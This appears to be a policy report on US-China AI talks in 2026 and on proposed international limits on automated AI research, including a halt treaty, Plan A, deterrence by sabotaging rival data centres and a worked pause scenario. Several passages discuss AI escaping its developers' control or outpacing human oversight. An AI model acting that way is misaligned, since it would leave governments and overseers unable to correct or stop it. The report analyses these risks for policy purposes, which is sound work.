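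In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only that decision and left each country free to use AI in, for example, the warning systems that inform it. This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes the agreement. The statement also included no way to check compliance. Sullivan valued it mostly as a precedent, "a breaking of the seal".

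### Three summits in 2026

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Trump visited Beijing the next month and told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026).

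China gave a more definite account four days later, when its foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same summit covers aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI.

The United States and China were slow to start talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry then announced that the countries had held their first AI dialogue, presumably meaning the first under Trump. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

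After the September summit, China and the United States each published a list of what they had agreed. The Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one. The lists match in substance. Both include a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another exchange by or in November, and a communication channel for incidents.

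The United States and China differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention any agreement on the name. Trump uses SI for all AI, so the difference is mostly symbolic for now. But AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident could argue that a channel for "SI incidents" does not cover today's models.

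Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that neither side explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

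A government also can't tell another about an incident it doesn't know about, and neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would therefore need domestic laws that require companies to report such incidents quickly.

Bessent set out the aims of the dialogue in a speech on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before their release. Sharing test methods would be useful, but pre-release tests would miss models that companies use only internally.

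Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, their third meeting that year. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails." According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them, or how they would apply.

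Bessent said more specifically the same day that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the leaders extended the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to major military operations. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions only human control of AI, not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither side has explained how the rule would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

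Both governments appear to endorse human control of AI as a principle, but the joint guardrails and the military rule appear to be American descriptions that China has not confirmed. The White House had not published its own account of the meeting by November 20, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Reports from the summit do not make clear whether officials held the round of the AI dialogue due that month.

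The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December. The month's main step so far has been a domestic meeting between American officials and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to carry out a safety agreement between the government and the industry. TNOnline's *EUA* reports that the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to set minimum standards for their technical controls by the end of January.

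This could affect the talks with China. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive discussions could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules also bind its own companies. An agreement with the industry is weaker than a law, but if the audits take place, American negotiators will be able to cite them as evidence that the companies are being held to safety rules.

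### The debate in Washington

David Sacks, one of Trump's main AI advisers, opposes any bargain with China on the pace of AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News in September, contrasting AI with the nuclear agreements of the Cold War. He also said China had already rejected a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

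Sacks's objection about verification is strong against a ban on all automated AI R&D, because such a ban would have to cover small secret experiments. It is much weaker against a cap on the largest training runs. It hardly applies to a warning channel, because neither country gives anything up by listening to the other's warnings.

Other opponents of a deal worry most about losing the lead. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* reports that in September Trump called the concern over AI's dangers a "hoax" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said, "You cannot do safety from second place." She has a point, since a country that falls behind has less influence over how others build the technology.

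Estimates of the American lead over China differ. After the September summit, Trump put it at one year or more, perhaps as much as two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of about four months for openly downloadable models, a field in which Chinese developers are strong. If Trump is right, American companies could slow down for several months and still be ahead, which weakens his argument against slowing down.

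Bessent is the most visible supporter of talks, but KJZZ reports that he takes a harder line than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favours selling chips to China. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Bessent's department had helped draft the latest restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

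The president's position is hard to predict. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Eight weeks later he announced joint guardrails with China. Chinese negotiators have good reason to wonder which position will last.

### The debate in Beijing

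Chinese officials rarely disagree in public, so outsiders infer the debate from speeches and articles. The most striking is a September article by Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. The Los Angeles Times reads it as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule, and quotes an American official who thought it reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

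The Associated Press instead emphasizes Chen's worry about people "with ulterior motives" using AI against China, and reports that Chen named OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as potential weapons. A government afraid of losing control of its own AI has a reason to want common limits, while one afraid of American AI may want to catch up as fast as it can. Chen probably holds both fears, and the article alone does not show which is stronger.

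Other evidence also suggests growing concern about control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that in a July speech Xi had mentioned technological loss of control as a risk, and that Chinese officials were following incidents such as the Hugging Face breach very closely. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI.

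Many in Beijing also suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. Amodei's September essay gave them evidence to cite, because it called for cooperation with China and for keeping the chip restrictions. The foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". Their suspicion is understandable, because under Amodei's plan China would accept a common speed limit while the United States kept its hardware advantage.

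Chinese scholars have suggested ways to cooperate despite the distrust. One, quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina, considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow work such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on testing. She warns that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other, which may be the best argument for the incident channel. A proposal from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would start with preventing terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, since both governments want to prevent this.

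These proposals largely avoid the research loop, and so does China's official position. Chinese diplomats argue that American companies are driving the most dangerous advances while China concentrates on using AI in its economy. Sullivan believes Chinese leaders really are less convinced than Americans that AI will soon match people at everything.

Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, thinks China is behind for lack of computing power rather than by choice. The heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained publicly about the shortage, and DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is human-level general AI. American officials accuse Chinese groups of copying the most advanced American models. A Chinese developer with a good enough coding model could start its own research loop, and Beijing would then find it much harder to dismiss the problem as American.

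### Lead first, or cooperate first?

Export controls are the strongest pressure the United States can put on Chinese AI development, and they dominated the Geneva talks. American policymakers disagree about whether to use them to widen the US lead before negotiating or to start cooperating before distrust gets worse.

Bessent made the case for widening the lead in May, when he said the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead". Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, told reporters that the Chinese officials in the earlier dialogue mainly wanted to catch up and were not interested in negotiating in good faith about shared risks. If so, China wants access to chips more than anything else from the United States, and a US government that gave it away early would have little left to trade. Chan's observation that China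 seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it falls behind supports this view.

A longer lead could also make American companies more careful. Anthropic promises in its policy to be most cautious when it is clearly ahead, and a distant rival puts less pressure on everyone. The Los Angeles Times reports that many in Washington regret earlier bargains with China, such as the one that brought it into the World Trade Organization, because they think China got more than it gave.

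One argument for cooperating first is that export controls may not change China's position before American companies fully automate AI research. Controls can also backfire. Chinese commentators expect them to make China's companies more self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026), and Trump said that if the United States won't sell chips, "they'll make them themselves". Greater self-sufficiency would also make an eventual agreement harder to verify, because chips are easiest to track while only a few companies can make the best ones.

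Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* cites as a working example the talks on safety at sea that American and Chinese military officers have long held under a 1998 agreement. The paper concludes that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful, and that governments should set them up before a crisis. But China has broken off the maritime talks during political disputes, most recently in 2022, so a similar forum on AI might close just when the two governments needed it.

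An accelerating research loop would raise the stakes of this choice. If progress became ten times as fast, as in the projection by Chan and colleagues, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The leader would have far more bargaining power but less reason to stop, and the country behind would have more reason to steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. If the leader waited to negotiate until its position was as strong as possible, the talks could take place when these dangers were greatest.

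Cooperating first is the better policy for modest steps. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to exclude export controls and cover only technical practice, which requires no concessions from either side. This seems workable, because the two governments agreed on the incident channel while the controls were in force and met in Shenzhen despite the new ones.

A limit on research is different because China would have to give up the chance to catch up. It would probably reject a freeze, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch plan. The United States would have to offer something in return, most obviously chips. Chip access is useful leverage only if the United States is willing to trade it, and Trump has said no more than that he might let China buy older chips. Neither government's list from September mentions trading chip access for limits on AI research.

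### What other countries have agreed

Several wider arrangements deal with advanced AI, but none of them limits automated AI R&D.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Does it address automated AI R&D? |
|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes, launched in 2024 | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, but not China | Not in its early joint tests, which covered matters such as languages, fraud and cybersecurity |
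| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including China's Zhipu AI | Not by name |
| International AI Safety Report, yearly since 2025 | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 countries, including China | Yes, as a possible cause of much faster progress, but it does not recommend policies |
| UN scientific panel, created in 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Its mandate allows it to study the subject but does not name it |
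| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created in 2025 | Governments of all member states, with companies and other groups | No specific mandate |

The Seoul commitments come closest to setting a limit. Companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, some of which now have thresholds for AI research. But no government or international body can penalise a company for breaking these promises.

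The network of institutes could become more useful if its members agreed on a common way to measure how much AI speeds up research. Some already work on the problem separately, as the UK AI Security Institute's November letter shows. But China is not in the network, and an agreement between the two leading countries would need China to accept the measure too.

The UN bodies have the widest membership but the least power. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that they cannot override governments that disagree, that they lack the technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that decisions by consensus tend towards the weakest terms every member will accept. It also thinks that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to secret model weights, and that the United States sees no reason to restrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate it at home. Serious international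 rules, it suggests, may come only after a crisis. The reaction to Mythos gives this view some support, since alarm about that one model did more to restart the talks than two years of diplomacy had.

The United States and China are each building coalitions. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan but no major Western democracy. The United States leads Pax Silica, which works with Japan, Britain, Australia and others on AI supply chains. Countries other than the two leading powers often care more about getting AI than about slowing it down. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister called for human control over AI, but Pakistan also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

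## What international arrangements are proposed, and who would control them?

Researchers have proposed far more international arrangements than governments have agreed to. The proposals range from shared guidelines, which two governments could adopt without a treaty, to a worldwide halt, and one strategy relies on threats of sabotage instead of an agreement. Each proposal has to specify what triggers action, who verifies the facts, who rules on disputes, what happens to a violator and how the limit ends. These choices also determine who would have power over AI research, which in the most ambitious designs would be mainly the United States and China.

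### Guidelines, licences and certificates

IFP proposes the mildest design, an "if-then" version of pacing. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff out of that research. Those resources could go into making AI safer, strengthening society's defences or bringing existing AI to more users. AI could still improve much faster than it does today, as long as jumps like the one in Mythos's hacking ability did not happen every day.

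People who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen could still agree on what to do if one starts. IFP wants American officials to develop guidelines with China through the existing dialogue, and with other countries through their national AI institutes. But there would be no penalty for breaking the guidelines, and a government that wanted its own companies to win could set the thresholds too high to have any effect.

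Belfield would add binding national rules. Companies would need approval before a frontier training run, much as they do before a rocket launch. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that each country's rules met common standards. A country without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Belfield would build this from the existing network of national AI institutes, and expects the work to take years or decades.

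The agency would also promote AI research and share its benefits. The IAEA combines similar roles, but combining promotion and control weakened Japan's nuclear regulator. Belfield's rules apply to large training runs, so they could miss a research loop that gets most of its gains from running an existing model.

In *International governance of civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues propose that an international body certify countries instead of companies, much as FATF assesses national rules on money laundering. Certified countries would refuse imports made using uncertified countries' AI, and could stop selling those countries chips. Each government would still regulate its own companies, which makes the plan easier to accept than foreign inspections of data centres. But the international body would learn little about any particular model, and a country could have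 good rules on paper while its regulator ignored what its leading company was doing.

### A halt or a managed slowdown

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than the roughly 4 × 10^24 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. People could go on using existing models.

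The chip limit makes the training limit harder to break. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the same chips could match the capability of a 10^24 run today in about seven months. The proposed treaty would therefore also ban research into better algorithms, a ban they admit is controversial and would normally be a bad idea.

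The draft treaty mainly restricts training because Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI development before models could do much of the work of AI research. They warned that once such a model existed, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require more invasive checks. AI progress has since made part of the draft outdated, and a treaty negotiated now would probably need those checks from the start.

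The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a less restrictive proposal called Plan A in July 2026. The plan would delay superintelligence until about 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Part of it is a story in which the United States makes only good choices while other countries pursue their own interests.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, describes a plan in which the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into licensed data centres open to each other's auditors. They would then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI was about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Once both countries were confident of success, they would give AI the final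 say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people kept control of ordinary policy.

The project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret effort using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The second estimate looks optimistic because a government that copied a leading model from a licensed data centre could start its secret project close to the frontier. Plan A tries to prevent such copying by searching staff and making the centres' outside connections so slow that copying a model would take decades.

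Plan A also has a deadline because arms control agreements tend to break down. The main American-Russian limits on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026.

### Deterrence without an agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a voluntary halt would last, since armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid. They argue that rival states already deter each other, because if one state's AI project seemed likely to give it lasting dominance or to escape its control, other states would disable the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

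A rival would begin with spying, then move to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, by hacking or, as a last resort, with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves customers.

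This strategy needs no treaty, but it could easily start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, missiles might be the only threat left. A government could also attack a data centre because it wrongly thought a dangerous model was there. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that nobody knows which AI advances a state would consider a reason to attack. A research loop makes such mistakes more likely, because from outside it looks much like ordinary use of a data centre.

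The table compares the six designs.

| Design | What triggers action | Who verifies | Who rules on disputes | Sanction | How the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared guidelines | Risky automated research passes a threshold | National AI institutes, with better tools later | Each government | None between states | When safety work makes further automation acceptable |
| International agency | A large training run | National regulators, checked by the agency | Regulators for companies, the agency for countries | No advanced chips | No fixed end |
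| Certified countries | National rules fall below a minimum standard | An international body | The same body | Lost trade, possibly no chips | When the country meets the standard |
| Halt treaty | Training, chips or research beyond set limits | A technical body and both leading powers | A council of the United States and China | From extra monitoring to military force | When both powers agree it is safe |
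| Plan A | AI reaches a shared ceiling | American and Chinese auditors | The two governments | No licensed chips, or collapse of the deal | Around 2040, if AI is reliably safe |
| Deterrence | A rival feels threatened | Spies, and inspectors if admitted | Nobody | Sabotage or attack | When states accept enough transparency |

### Who would run the treaty

The halt treaty is the most explicit about who would be in charge. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and proposes changes to the limits. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could invite other governments to join its debates, but they would have no vote.

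The council would also have to approve surprise inspections unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections in their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow countries to refuse such inspections.

The draft would also let any member act alone against a violator on credible evidence, normally starting with economic sanctions but using sabotage or military force if necessary. The council would review the action afterwards. If the two leading powers fell out, the treaty would therefore work much like deterrence without an agreement. It would still give both countries better information about each other, which should make a mistaken attack less likely.

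### One case, day by day

Suppose both countries have adopted national rules, a warning channel and some of the treaty's inspection procedures. They have also agreed on a trigger point, which a company reaches when AI completes half of its research work with only high-level human supervision. (At Anthropic, the share was 26% in August 2026.) An American company then reaches that point with an internal model.

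A government supervisor inside the company sees this in the logs the same day. The company has 72 hours to send a written report, the deadline New York sets for serious incidents. A day later the American regulator orders the company to pause its automated research, though customers can keep using its models. The government also informs China that day. China asks for an explanation, which the treaty requires within five days.

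The explanation does not satisfy China, so it asks for an inspection. The council takes two days to approve it, and inspectors enter within another 24 hours, the treaty's limit. They need a week to check the records and re-run a sample of the work. No proposal sets times for the regulator's order, the council's approval or the inspection, so the one day, two days and one week given here are guesses.

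The table shows how much AI would advance if the research continued throughout. One column assumes twice the normal pace, about what METR found at Anthropic this autumn. The other uses Chan and colleagues' projection that, about a year and a half after full automation, a year's progress would take about five weeks.

| Day | Event | Progress at twice the normal pace | Progress in a fast loop |
|---|---|---|---|
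| 3 | Company's report is due | 6 days | 1 month |
| 4 | Regulator orders a pause and China is told | 8 days | 6 weeks |
| 9 | American explanation is due | 18 days | 3 months |
| 12 | Inspectors enter | 24 days | 4 months |
| 19 | Inspectors report | 38 days | 6½ months |

The pause therefore has to come before the parties argue about whether it is justified. If it takes effect on day 4, the company loses some research time during the next two weeks of diplomacy, but the delay adds little danger. If the company can continue until the inspectors report, a fast loop makes more than six months' worth of progress. A supervisor with the power to freeze the work for a few days could stop it on the first day. Under the quarterly summaries that California and New York now require, the regulator might not learn of the change for three months, during which a fast loop would make about two and a half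 years' worth of progress.

A low trigger also gives officials more time. At twice the normal pace, even the full 19 days would allow little more than five weeks of ordinary progress, so the same officials could cope with the same deadlines. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

China would want proof that the company has stopped the research and that nobody is running a copy of the model elsewhere. Inspectors can check the declared data centre, but China would have to rely mostly on its own intelligence services to find hidden copies. It might accept the remaining doubt more readily if its companies could keep working until they reached the same trigger. The American company's rivals would then catch up, which Congress might find hard to defend.

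The chain could break before anyone reports anything, because a company could stay below the trigger by having an employee click "approve" on work that nobody has really read. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines would work. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. But if the trigger is vague, the company can always dispute that it has crossed it. The supervisor would need some discretion to look beyond the agreed number.

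The American government might also decide not to pause its own company, especially if it believed China was close behind. The warning could backfire, because China would learn from it that an American company had a model worth stealing or sabotaging, and would not yet have any proof that the research had stopped. The United States would have good reason to secure the model's weights before sending the warning, but if China found out another way first, the delay would look like concealment.

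### Obstacles that better verification would not remove

Even perfect monitoring of members would not bind countries that haven't joined the deal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Countries outside the deal are therefore a small problem for a pause of a few months but a serious one for a halt lasting decades.

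The treaty would deny non-members advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and could punish them if they built their own. Plan A would offer non-members data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces. Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan promise to follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

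Copying is harder to deal with because governments cannot recall an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. If such models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a capability that triggers a pause in January could be free to download by May. The agreement would therefore have to cover developers of open models too, and they would have to stop before publication. The treaty would limit further training of existing models, but people could still run them for research.

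Thieves could spread a model even faster. According to *Against racing to AGI*, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale whose top level protects against the most capable states. They are very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, so chip controls would still be useful after a theft. But a government with the stolen model and thousands of untracked chips could restart a research loop that another country had just paused.

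Even good evidence would not force a great power to comply. Scher and colleagues support their provisions on force with examples such as the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. The draft also asks members not to retaliate if another member attacks a forbidden project on their soil, but neither Washington nor Beijing would be likely to keep that promise. For the two leading powers, the realistic sanction is that the other resumes its own research, which deters a government only if it fears the race more than it hopes to win.

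Emergency powers could also outlast the emergency. The treaty would require each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in related fields and punishes forbidden work. Inspectors could interview scientists and monitor their employment. A government could use the same powers against critics or inconvenient companies.

The treaty would let the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, with the good safeguard that the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments lift the limits after safety researchers have built up a record of success over several years, but do not specify the exact conditions. Changing the treaty would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the limits in place after the danger had passed.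 A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Automatic expiry would protect better against abuse. But if a limit lapses unless both powers renew it, either can restart the race by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would require regular renewal of limits on research but let monitoring continue by default, so that each country could still see what the other was doing if the limits lapsed.

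### Would a global authority concentrate power?

Critics of a global authority fear that it would protect the current leaders in AI. The treaty would give two governments a veto over research in every member country. Belfield's proposals include an American-led partnership with allies that would gradually take over frontier training runs. Under Plan A, existing companies would still train the models, and most other governments would have little more than observer status. A start-up or a small country could reasonably object to rules written by those already ahead.

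Scher and colleagues reply that the race would concentrate power far more. They think that if one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. Chan and colleagues also warn that a fast loop could leave courts, legislatures and rival states unable to check whoever controlled it. Plan A's supporters add that the plan would spread AI to more companies and countries, according to Axios.

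This is a good reply for anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real possibility in the next few years, but for anyone who doesn't, the treaty would create a powerful authority to prevent something that was not going to happen. Milder measures are easier to defend to both groups, so IFP asks that any measure avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Adding members to the council would make the treaty fairer, but because the treaty requires unanimity, each new member would also have a veto.

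### What would delay cost?

Slower AI progress could delay cures and reduce economic growth. IFP stresses these drawbacks, but thinks that moving chips from automated research to practical uses could offset some of them. It also warns that governments without a careful plan may respond to a crisis with a worse policy, such as a ban on new data centres.

As a rough calculation, suppose a one-year delay postponed treatments that would have prevented 1% of the world's 60 million or so annual deaths, or about 600,000. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, as Scher and colleagues report many experts do, removing less than a thousandth of the risk would be enough. So the main disagreement is about whether the danger is real and whether delay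 would reduce it at all.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doesn't think the world has to choose between safety and growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. He thinks the economy could double every year even under Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That forecast is far outside historical experience and depends on the same expectations about AI that make him want to slow it down. If AI turns out to be much less powerful, Plan A would still impose inspections and chip controls but wouldn't bring the growth he predicts.

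### Should resilience come first?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would instead put most of the effort into preparing society to live with highly capable AI models, by strengthening its defences and reforming its institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and such models to stay widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and think human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities do.

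Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years, so faster and safer ways to test drugs could matter more than a better model. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself and to assuming that controlling AI's capabilities is the main way to keep people safe. An earlier essay on the same website, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), goes further and argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse, for example by increasing inequality, if AI behaved like earlier technologies.

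Open and stolen models are hard to contain, which is a strong argument for resilience. If some models will escape the limits, hospitals, power companies and banks need protection with or without a treaty. Most of this work needs no agreement with China, and it would also help against ordinary hackers and natural epidemics. IFP recommends more spending on cybersecurity and biosecurity alongside its work on pacing.

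Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks may continue to take far fewer resources than any defence against them, and that attackers may have a head start even where defenders eventually win. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI speeding up the design of both a virus and a vaccine. The virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. A fast loop would leave less time for that work.

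Resilience and limits are therefore more compatible than the debate suggests. A pause of a few months could let software companies fix flaws that a new model had found, provided they used the time. But stronger institutions would be a poor substitute for limits if the main danger were a system that its own developer could not control. Kapoor and colleagues think testing whether AI can do open-ended research can give people early warning of such a system, and they plan to repeat those tests as models improve.
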